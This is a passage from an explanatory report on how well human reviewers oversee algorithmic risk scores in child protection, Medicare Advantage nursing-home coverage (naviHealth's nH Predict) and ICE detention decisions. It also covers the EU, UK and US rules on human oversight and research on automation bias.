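Total hospital visits barely changed, so the results don't suggest that families had stopped seeking care. The score probably prevented some harm, though the trial leaves the amount very uncertain. Since the tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that, even a small benefit could justify the expense.

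### Better choices without more investigations

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of children whether or not they could see a score. They didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score, so any reduction in harm had some other cause.

Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped by summarising a family's history, which left teams more attention for information the tool didn't have, such as the new allegation and changes in the family's situation. A child with a short record might still need an investigation urgently, and the county might not need to investigate a child with a long record again if it had just done so.

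The main evidence comes from the children whose reports teams closed. Random assignment had made the two groups similar at the start, so if closed cases turned out better in one group, its teams had probably chosen more suitable cases to close. Children in closed cases scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index when teams had the risk score, although this difference was just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. Investigators, who normally didn't see the risk score, also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group whose teams had it, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

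This account requires investigations to be very effective, because better choices about whom to investigate would not have protected anyone on their own. About 70 per cent of children had their reports closed, so if those children were 0.06 standard deviations less at risk, the 30 per cent whom teams investigated must have been about 0.14 more at risk than investigated children in the control group. The overall fall of 0.05 implies that they ended up with no more harm than the control group's investigated children, so investigation and the help that followed would have had to offset all of the extra risk. That is possible, and the margins of error are wide.

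The evidence on what teams discussed is weaker. When teams had the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 per cent, and the share with words about time rose from 65 to 69 per cent. The words about time include "new" and "current", which fit the researchers' account, but also "prior" and "history", which could refer to the record that the score summarises. A computer model that used the notes to predict whether a team had access to a score did only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.55).

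The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases. About half of the reports had notes with signs of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear". For those reports the harm index fell by about 0.10, while for the rest it didn't fall. The pattern was similar for reports that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. Similarly, supervisors in Allegheny County said they relied on their tool most when a report was doubtful.

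Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the scores might instead have helped by reminding teams to think about the family's history, whatever the number was. In that case, a checklist might have helped as much as a prediction.

### Would the score alone have done as well?

The trial had no group in which staff used the score alone to decide whether to investigate. The law requires an investigation for some allegations even if the family has no history, while other allegations can't justify one no matter how long the history is. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened under a simple rule of investigating the 30 per cent of children with the highest predicted risk.

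They took the control group, where workers had decided without a score, and sorted the children by what the workers did and what the rule would have done:

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without the investigation |
| **Workers closed** | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation from the child's actual harm | Use the child's actual outcome |

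The assumption in the top right cell favours the rule, because it means that not investigating these children causes no added harm. For the bottom left cell, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of benefits. They never assumed that an investigation would reduce a child's harm below the level for a child with no relevant hospital visits.

For assumed benefits of up to one standard deviation, workers with the score did better than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. For larger assumed benefits, the two did about equally well. This estimate therefore does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that workers and the tool together "would outperform" the tool alone.

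The estimate could also understate the benefit of a rule that finds many children with very high harm, because it assumes that an investigation reduces every child's harm by the same amount, down to the floor. Among the worst 1 per cent, the harm index ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the average. If an investigation would halve a child's harm, it would prevent five standard deviations of harm for a child at 10, but the estimate would count no more than the fixed amount.

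Making investigation the default for the highest scores, as Allegheny County does, would have helped the county much less once its teams could see the scores. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports teams closed, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only about 0.1 above average where teams could see the score.

This comparison is some of the best evidence that reviewers can disagree with a high score for good reasons. Teams that saw a 20 and still closed the report seem to have picked children who were in less danger than their scores indicated. But the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the comparison covers only one of the 20 possible scores.

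### Weaker evidence from two other counties

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran the earlier Douglas County trial, which produced the meeting transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues analysed. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial found that discussions were slightly shorter and that how often teams investigated changed somewhat. It had too little statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to children, partly because the pandemic disrupted it.

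Douglas County's method of random assignment also made such effects harder to detect. The county randomised teams each day, so a family could come before a team with the score one month and a team without it the next. If half of the teams had the score, a family with three reports would have a seven in eight chance of coming before at least one of those teams. Few frequently reported families would then be reviewed only by teams without the score, and these are the families the tool has the most information about. The absence of a clear benefit in Douglas County is therefore weak evidence against the tool.

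When teams see the score might also affect outcomes. Douglas County's teams opened it after they had reached a decision, and the transcripts show that they rarely changed that decision. In the larger trial, teams saw the score while they could still use it to direct their discussion. No study has randomised when teams see the score and then followed the children, so this remains a guess.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied the county whose software could display scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Their data cover October 2020 to September 2023, and the tool was introduced in December 2021. When a team screens in a report, the county responds with either a formal investigation, which must end in a finding, or a less intrusive family assessment. The paper contradicts itself about low-risk reports. Its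 abstract says that access to the score reduced the rate at which they were screened in, but a passage in the results says that the rate increased.

The tables support the abstract on this point. The figures below show the change, in percentage points, when a score was available. They come from the estimates with the most adjustments, which account for the supervisor, the date and the features of each report.

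| Risk category | All reports screened in | Formal investigation | Family assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | +1.2 | −4.9 |
| Low | −4.0 | +2.5 | −6.5 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| High | +4.8 | +7.1 | −2.6 |
| Very high | +1.6 | +3.0 | −1.6 |

Teams with a score screened in slightly fewer reports at the lower levels of risk and slightly more at the higher ones. The fall of 3.7 points for very low risk could be due to chance. Family assessments fell at every level, so these estimates give little support to the abstract's claim that the score also moved cases towards the less intrusive response.

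Even these modest changes might have a cause other than the score. After the tool's launch, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was 11 in both sessions. The sessions evidently differed in other ways, such as medical staff making more of the reports in the afternoon. A difference-in-differences analysis could account for this by checking whether the gap between mornings and afternoons changed after the tool's launch. The abstract describes the study as this kind of analysis, but according to the paper's discussion, unreliable timestamps made it impossible.

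Haim and Vaithianathan also compare cases in which teams used the score with cases in which they didn't. Teams screened in 46 per cent of children when they used the score and 39 per cent when they didn't. This comparison can't show what the score caused, because teams may have opened it for the more worrying reports. The comparison is also unstable. In one table, children in cases where teams used the score were less likely to be reported again within two years, but in another they were more likely.

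The authors report that the effects faded over time even though teams used the tool more. They suggest that workers had either learned what they could from it or stopped paying attention to it. Both explanations are plausible, but no table shows the effects for each period, so readers can't judge how quickly the effects faded or whether the decline was more than chance.

All of this is consistent with the Colorado trial. The trial found less harm without any clear change in how often teams investigated children at each score, so a study that measured only those rates would have missed the benefit.

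### Racial disparities and consistency

The Colorado trial provides little evidence about race, because only 170 of its children were recorded as Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams that did not see the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children. The gap almost disappeared among teams that saw the score, but some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The result is not statistically significant in the analysis the researchers had planned, which uses the full range of scores. Across all scores, the gap fell by 13 percentage points, which is also not statistically significant.

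The score's effect on gaps in harm is just as uncertain. In the estimates, access to the score more than halved the gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of the four reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported strong evidence for the four reductions when they were tested together (p < 0.01). Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a problem with a software command, and the corrected p-value is 0.36.

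*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 79,725 reports from Allegheny County between 2010 and 2019. About half involved a Black child. Before the tool launched in August 2016, screeners investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. After the launch, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar features and the same score, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

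Most of the change came at scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell from about nine points to three. The county sends most of these reports to investigation by default, so screeners have less room to treat families differently. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, but at the highest scores the reduction lasted. This fits the earlier finding that the tool changed screeners' decisions mainly at the cutoff of 18. It also suggests that the reduction came largely from the default, and that a county that only displays a score is unlikely to see the same result.

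Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the racial gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed by 1.7 percentage points, about half of the original gap. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. To allow for other changes in the county, they used a comparison group of reports that the county must investigate by law, since the tool could not affect those decisions. The screening results have no such comparison group, so another reform at about the same time could explain part of them.

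Screeners could have narrowed the gap by overlooking children in danger, so the researchers counted reports that screeners closed but that were followed by the child's removal within six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of reports about white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent of reports about Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. At the highest scores, however, investigations that did not lead to a removal became more common, as expected when a default sends more families to investigation. The county's data don't show whether those investigations helped or harmed the families.

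Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince reached similar conclusions in an independent evaluation in 2019. Grimon and Mills report that this evaluation also found that racial disparities fell with the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that it suggested decisions to investigate became more accurate, particularly for white children, though it followed the tool for only 17 months and had limited statistical power.

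Critics of the tool can instead cite Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found a much wider racial gap under the tool alone than in the workers' decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to work without people. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) likewise describes the tool as support for screeners' decisions.

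The reply fairly describes county policy, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Rittenhouse and colleagues show what happened when workers gained a tool, but not what would happen if the workers stopped correcting it, which is what their critics ask. That could matter if staff became busier or more afraid to disagree.

A broader study, *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024), found an effect in the same direction as the Allegheny results. It used data from 121 counties in eight states, some of which adopted tools for use during investigations rather than at screening. Adoption reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 per cent, mostly among low-risk, Hispanic and Black children. But investigators decide what to confirm, so the fall may reflect a change in their findings rather than in how parents treated children.

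Allegheny County also wanted its screeners to make more consistent decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap in screening for each of 29 screeners and found that the variance of these gaps fell by a factor of more than four after the launch, so the typical gap's distance from the average roughly halved.

Some of that fall may be due to small samples. The researchers included anyone who had handled at least 20 reports in each period. With ten reports about Black children and ten about white children, a screener's measured gap could easily be 20 points too high or too low by chance. If the screeners handled more reports after the launch than before, their measured gaps would have moved closer together even if nobody had changed how they worked. Screeners with similar racial gaps could also still disagree about individual families. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*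 found that senior screeners still investigated more often than juniors at the same score.

### Testing the score or testing the reviewer

Suppose a trial finds that 100 children come to harm when workers decide without a score, and 95 when they have one. The trial shows that giving workers the score prevents harm to five children. It doesn't show whether workers using the score made better decisions than the score alone would have.

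Whether workers' judgement improves on the score depends on how many children would come to harm if the score decided alone. If the number is 110, the workers' judgement prevents harm to 15 children. If it is 90, five more children come to harm because workers depart from the score. The trial would give the same result in both cases.

The Colorado and Douglas County trials and the study of morning and afternoon sessions all compare workers who could see a score with workers who couldn't. The Allegheny study compares screeners before and after they had the tool, its defaults and supervisors who could override those defaults, so it can't isolate the effect of the overrides. None of these studies compares a tool with human review to the same tool without it, so their results don't prove that human review makes a county's tool safe.

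The estimates of what a tool would do alone address the reviewer's contribution, but they depend on assumptions about children whom the tool would have treated differently, which is the selective labels problem again.

The US Veterans Health Administration tested case review more directly, in a randomised trial that made review mandatory for some of the patients whom a model had flagged for opioid risk. When both groups consist of flagged patients, a difference between them reflects the requirement to review rather than the model's prediction. Staff who review a case may also change the patient's prescription or arrange other treatment, so the trial measures the combined effect of the review and the care that follows, and can't isolate the reviewers' judgement.

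## How free are reviewers to disagree?

Staff who must review every case, under a rule like the one the Veterans Health Administration tested, may still be unable to act on what they find. That depends on their targets, the forms they fill in and the options the software gives them. In two American organisations, staff decisions came to match the software's output closely, but for opposite reasons. Managers at naviHealth, a company that manages care for health insurers, reportedly pressed staff to keep to the software's predictions. At the US immigration agency, headquarters changed the software until its output matched staff decisions.

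### A target tied to the prediction

naviHealth works for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought the company in 2020. A naviHealth program called nH Predict compares each patient with a database of six million earlier patients, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It then estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. This is a length of stay and not a risk score, but the case manager's position is familiar: software produces a number from records, and a person may argue for something else.

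Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, reconstructed the procedure from internal documents and interviews with former employees. Case managers gathered the medical records, ran the program, and either asked for more days or recommended that payment stop. One of the company's doctors then made the decision. In theory, both the case manager and the doctor could depart from the program's prediction.

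In 2022, however, the company set case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, and in 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so one patient could stay longer if another left early. If the program predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. The 2023 target also counted short stays, in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention these stays. Because they lower the total, the target may have tightened less than the two percentages suggest.

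Even so, 1 per cent leaves very little room. Suppose a case manager handles 400 patients a year and the program predicts 17 days for each, or 6,800 days in all. Suppose too that the predictions are right on average, and that individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. If the stays are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of

8 × √400 = 160 days

An allowance of 1 per cent is only 68 days. A case manager who judged every patient correctly would exceed it by chance in about one year in three. With a 3 per cent allowance, or 204 days, this would happen in about one year in ten. To reduce this risk further, the case manager would have to get some patients discharged before they were ready.

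UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth did not use the program to deny care or give staff incentives to use it that way. It said medical directors made the decisions under Medicare's coverage rules. A naviHealth spokesperson added that the 1 per cent target used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to the care of individual patients.

The documents are only partly consistent with this reply. One listed the length-of-stay target among a case manager's goals for 2023, and a staff presentation showed how case managers had performed against it each month. There is less evidence that case managers were punished for missing it. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing goals that included the target, but she had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Two other former case managers described similar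 pressure anonymously. The documents don't show how often case managers were fired for missing the target.

The doctors' final say was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a doctor who doesn't read the case manager's reasons adds little judgement to the decision. In 2021, employees complained that doctors were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told the reporters that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read the whole file.

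Case managers also said that they were sometimes afraid to request more days and that the company refused most of the requests they did make, so some disagreement probably went unrecorded. Many patients can't afford to stay once payment stops, so ending payment on day 17 can make a prediction of 17 days come true. A close match between stays and predictions would therefore be weak evidence that the program was accurate or that staff agreed with it.

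Several former employees nevertheless found the program useful for understanding what patients needed. The company also had a legitimate reason to watch long stays, because nursing homes had for decades earned more by keeping some patients longer than necessary. But it could have checked whether a sample of extensions had sound medical reasons, instead of using a target for total days, which doesn't distinguish a justified extra week from a wasted one.

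### Where the lawsuit stands

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate comes from the complaint. Potter explains that this figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, if 10,000 patients received refusals, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those reversals are worrying, but patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and nobody has tested the other 9,980 refusals.

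UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide the named patients' cases. The judge refused in September 2025 (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). That question was narrow, because a doctor could have signed every refusal even if targets discouraged case managers from recommending anything else. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

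The court has not yet decided whether the company broke its insurance contracts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer, gave the families' experts more time and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

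Other insurers face similar suits. Potter reports that a complaint against Cigna alleges that a system let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors had no time to find a reason to disagree, even though they had full authority to do so.

### When the software gives way to the staff

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people the United States wants to deport, introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012. The tool was supposed to reduce detention by identifying people who could safely wait for their hearings at home. It used more than 100 factors from databases and an interview to rate each person's risk to public safety and risk of absconding separately as low, medium or high.

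*Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) uses the tool's rules and records of 454,891 cases, obtained through freedom of information requests. At first the tool could recommend release, detention with the option of release on bond, or detention without bond. In about 22 per cent of cases it made no recommendation and left the choice to a supervisor.

An ICE officer had to state whether they agreed with the recommendation, and give reasons only if they didn't. A supervisor then read the recommendation and the officer's comments and made the final decision. The results and any reasons went into the person's file. ICE did not share the tool's results with the person, their lawyer or the immigration judge who might review the detention, so none of them could point out an error in the scoring.

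Reviewers at ICE had a lot of freedom to disagree with the tool, and the agency took their disagreement into account when it revised the scoring. In January 2014 it told its field offices that it was changing the scoring to match its priorities and officers' actual decisions, so that supervisors would need to override the tool less often. In 2013, for example, a single recent conviction for drug possession scored 2 points, and anyone with up to 4 points was rated a low risk to public safety. From January 2014 the same conviction scored 4 points and the low band stopped at 3, so the person was rated a medium risk, which ruled out a recommendation of release.

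In February 2015, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond. The final decisions became harsher over the same years:

| Period | Cases | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to December 2013 | 170,437 | 73.2% | 16.4% | 10.4% |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 124,543 | 77.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| February 2015 to October 2016 | 159,911 | 91.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

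The clearest evidence on overrides comes from ICE in 2017. In February, supervisors overrode about 15 per cent of the tool's recommendations for people it rated a low risk to public safety. By May they were overriding almost 40 per cent. In June, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release for anyone, and the override rate quickly fell. Nobody had shown that the earlier recommendations were wrong. Supervisors could now detain low-risk people without overriding a release recommendation, while an officer who wanted to release someone had to explain any disagreement with a recommendation to detain.

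Koulish and Evans conclude that a punitive culture among officers defeated the reform, and New York's records support them. In 2013, the local office detained without bond about 40 per cent of people rated low for both kinds of risk, and by 2018 it was detaining all of them without bond. But the national figures don't isolate officers' own preferences. The law required ICE to detain about 18 per cent of the people in the data, whatever their scores, and more than half of the people in a national sample were in fast-track procedures or had earlier deportation orders. The rise in overrides in early 2017 followed a change of president and a new policy of arresting people regardless of risk, so some officers may have been following what they believed were orders.

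Comparing final decisions with the tool's published scoring table would also miscount overrides. In the last of the three periods, the table would have left 54 per cent of cases to a supervisor without a recommendation. Only about 22 per cent went that way, presumably because other rules, such as those on mandatory detention, came first. An analyst who used the table would therefore record the wrong recommendation for many people and count disagreements that never happened.

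Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, argues that software could protect routine immigration decisions from political pressure by making the first decision instead of officials. The argument has some appeal, since the 2013 tool recommended release for some people whom officers went on to detain. But software can provide this protection only if the people under political pressure can't change its settings, and ICE's headquarters could rewrite the tool. Koulish and Evans count nineteen such rewrites between 2012 and 2016.

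### Time, extra steps and blame

At most agencies, a heavy caseload may be enough to discourage disagreement, even without a target or a rewritten tool. One naviHealth case manager told Ross and Herman about a list of 27 patients that had grown to 40 during one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an hour for each patient, in which the case manager has to collect documents, attend meetings, speak to the patient or family, and run the program. A case manager who spends an extra hour building a case against one prediction has less time for other patients.

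Requiring extra steps only for disagreement, as ICE, the Home Office and the Spanish police did, adds to the pressure to agree. If agreeing takes one minute and disagreeing takes fifteen, a tired worker will tend to disagree only when the tool seems badly wrong, and let smaller errors through.

There are reasonable arguments for making overrides harder. Federal probation officers' overrides made risk levels less accurate, and requiring reasons may deter people from acting on a hunch. But extra steps alone deter good overrides as well as bad ones. An agency that wants better overrides also needs to review the reasons staff give and tell them which were sound.

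Fear of blame may explain why federal probation officers mostly raised risk levels, and it is harder to remove with a better form. If a screener closes 100 high-scoring reports for good reasons and two of the children later come to serious harm, both files will show that a named person overruled the software, while the other 98 decisions will attract no attention.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she argues that blame for failures in automated systems often falls on a human operator who had little control over them. An inquiry can also ask reviewers why they followed a score that was obviously wrong, but "I followed the procedure" is usually the easier defence. Managers could weaken the incentive to agree with the score by judging an override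 on what the worker knew at the time, and by reviewing some overrides that turned out well.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has the most detailed rules. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for policing, migration control and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

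Lawyers could use that wording to challenge a target like naviHealth's. An employer that disciplines staff for departing from a prediction has arguably not given them authority or support. But the Act doesn't mention performance targets, caseloads or discipline, so a court would have to interpret the wording to cover them.

The Act's rules on records are weaker. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. An agency could store every score and the time it appeared without recording whether the reviewer agreed. Six months is also too short for many of the tools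 in child protection and probation, which predict events over two years. Unless the agency keeps its logs for longer, it may delete them before anyone can check whether the tool or the reviewer was right.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the ICE tool, with its hand-set points and cutoffs, might have been exempt altogether.

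Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, restricts decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. Organisations used to be able to argue that a score was only advice and that a person made the decision later. The EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

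Such a decision is lawful only with the person's explicit consent, under a law that authorises it, or if a contract makes it necessary. If the basis is consent or a contract, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the result. The court didn't say how closely decisions must follow a score before a lender counts as drawing strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Agencies and their critics may therefore use agreement rates, despite their weaknesses, as evidence of how strongly decisions depend on a score.

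The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes computing a risk score from someone's personal data. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. If the human involvement isn't meaningful, the people affected must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These requirements give an agency a reason to claim that its reviewers really make the decisions, but the Act doesn't require the agency to record their disagreements as proof.

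The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets rules for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide suitable human oversight and intervention. They must also seek feedback from users and, where appropriate, offer people an appeal to a human. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memorandum doesn't bind counties such as Allegheny or private insurers such as UnitedHealth.

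| Rules | Must disagreement be possible? | Must it be recorded? | Must anyone examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Not expressly | Only as part of general monitoring |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | Yes, where a person has a right to human intervention | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, for human involvement to be meaningful | No specific duty | No specific duty |
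| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, by implication | Not expressly | Only through general monitoring and user feedback |

European and British organisations have a general duty to show that they comply with data protection law. A record of overrides, with reasons, would help them do so. But they choose which evidence to use, and an organisation with an embarrassing override rate has little incentive to use this record.

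Medicare's rules protect an employee's disagreement only indirectly, by making it unlawful to ignore the facts about the patient that support it. Ross and Herman cite a 1987 ruling, Fox v. Bowen, that nursing-home patients are entitled to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy. Medicare has also told insurers that, from 2024, they can't rely on their own technology to deny care.

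### Does a right to disagree make a bad tool respectable?

Ben Green, a researcher on government and technology, thinks laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests people do badly. Green argues that this ineffective safeguard also makes flawed tools easier to adopt, because officials can answer complaints about errors or bias by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame that human.

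naviHealth's defence follows the pattern Green describes. Asked about a program that had set the timetable for ending people's care, the company answered that doctors made the decisions. It hadn't published any study of how well the program predicted patients' needs, and the presence of a doctor made that omission look less serious.

Green's evidence that people are poor overseers is more mixed than his argument requires. Screeners in Allegheny County often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low, and children in the Colorado trial probably came to less harm when teams had both a score and their own judgement. Adding a human does not always make a tool safe, though, because probation officers' overrides had the opposite effect. The results suggest that whether human review helps depends on what the reviewer knows and is allowed to do.

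*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) offers a better reply, which is that people in automated systems do many jobs besides correcting errors. They can explain a decision, listen to someone it affects, or take responsibility for it. The paper argues that laws should specify which job the human is there to do and provide what that job requires. A doctor who predicts lengths of stay no better than the software is still useful if they can tell a family why payment is ending and change the decision after hearing that the patient can't climb the stairs at home.

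This answers the suggestion that human review is pointless, but Green's complaint about legitimacy still applies wherever the reviewer lacks time or authority. He proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. With a 1 per cent target in place, naviHealth would have found both parts hard to satisfy. For ICE, approval at the start would not have been enough, because the tool that reviewers agreed with in late 2017 was very different from the one the agency had launched to reduce detention.

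## Does having to record a judgement improve it?

Green proposes that agencies should have to prove their oversight works. An agency under that requirement would probably start by adding a field to its form where case managers mark whether they agree with the score, since this is easy to do. Supporters expect the field to improve judgements as well as produce data, because case managers have to form an opinion before they can enter one, and may take more care if someone could later ask them to defend it. Sceptics expect ticking "agree" to become a habit within a few hundred cases. If only "disagree" opens a second box for reasons, agreeing is also less work, which encourages the habit.

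None of the field studies described so far directly tested whether recording a judgement improves it. To do so, an agency would show scores to all its case managers, ask a randomly chosen half to record whether they agree, and compare the two halves' decisions and what later happened to the people they assessed. The Colorado and Douglas County trials varied whether teams could see a score, and Allegheny County introduced its locked ratings for every screener at once.

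US federal probation officers had to justify discretionary overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, but those overrides still made the risk levels less accurate. Requiring a written reason therefore doesn't guarantee a good decision. The requirement may still have helped, because without it officers might have made more overrides, or worse ones. The rest of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, hospital records and one British benefits system.

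### Committing before the advice appears

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick response and make people think. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One forcing function made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

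The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance (here, accepting wrong suggestions) compared with simply showing people the suggestion and an explanation. This is the best evidence for the supporters, because the experiment changed how people received the advice and measured what they did with it. But the main result combines the three functions, so it doesn't show how much committing first achieves alone. The participants were also choosing ingredients, without a caseload or a family waiting for a decision.

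Two other findings support the sceptics' view. The forcing functions were most useful to people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. Requiring a recorded judgement may therefore help least with the workers who are most likely to click without thinking. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. An agency's staff use the same form every day, so they have more opportunity than the participants did to find ways around it, such as entering a placeholder judgement to make the score appear.

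A prompt that makes reviewers reject more wrong scores may also make them reject more right ones, so reducing overreliance doesn't always reduce mistakes. An agency that adopts such a prompt needs to measure both effects.

Portela and colleagues' experiment with the Catalan prison tool can't show whether having to record a judgement improves it. Everyone who saw the tool's prediction had already made their own, so there was no group that saw the prediction first.

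Recording a judgement before seeing the score might make reviewers less willing to change it. Douglas County's teams decided before they opened the score and then mostly defended their decisions, although nobody knows whether they would have been more open-minded if they had seen it earlier. For now, the case for asking for a judgement first rests on a laboratory result about thinking and on the practical benefit of having a record of the worker's own view. The record is the stronger reason because it is useful even if the worker's decision never improves.

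### Answering to someone

The supporters also claim that people take more care when they expect to answer for a decision. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this in the laboratory with a simulated flight task. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the automated aid had failed to flag. They were also less likely to follow the aid when more reliable information contradicted it.

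This supports holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, but not for agreement. A tick box makes them accountable for accuracy only if somebody checks the answers. naviHealth's case managers were accountable for how closely nursing-home stays matched a prediction, and some of Allegheny County's workers went along with high scores because they believed managers were counting their overrides. In both places, more accountability for agreement would probably have produced more deference.

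Accuracy is also much easier to judge in a simulator. The experimenters knew at once whether a participant had made a mistake, whereas a child protection supervisor may wait two years for an outcome and still not know whether the decision was reasonable. Supervisors could instead check whether the worker read the file, noticed the important facts and gave a reason that fits them. No field study has shown that such checks have the effect accountability had in the laboratory.

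### Habitual clicks in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with forms on which professionals accept or reject a computer's advice. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous interaction with another medicine. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, and many systems prompt for a reason.

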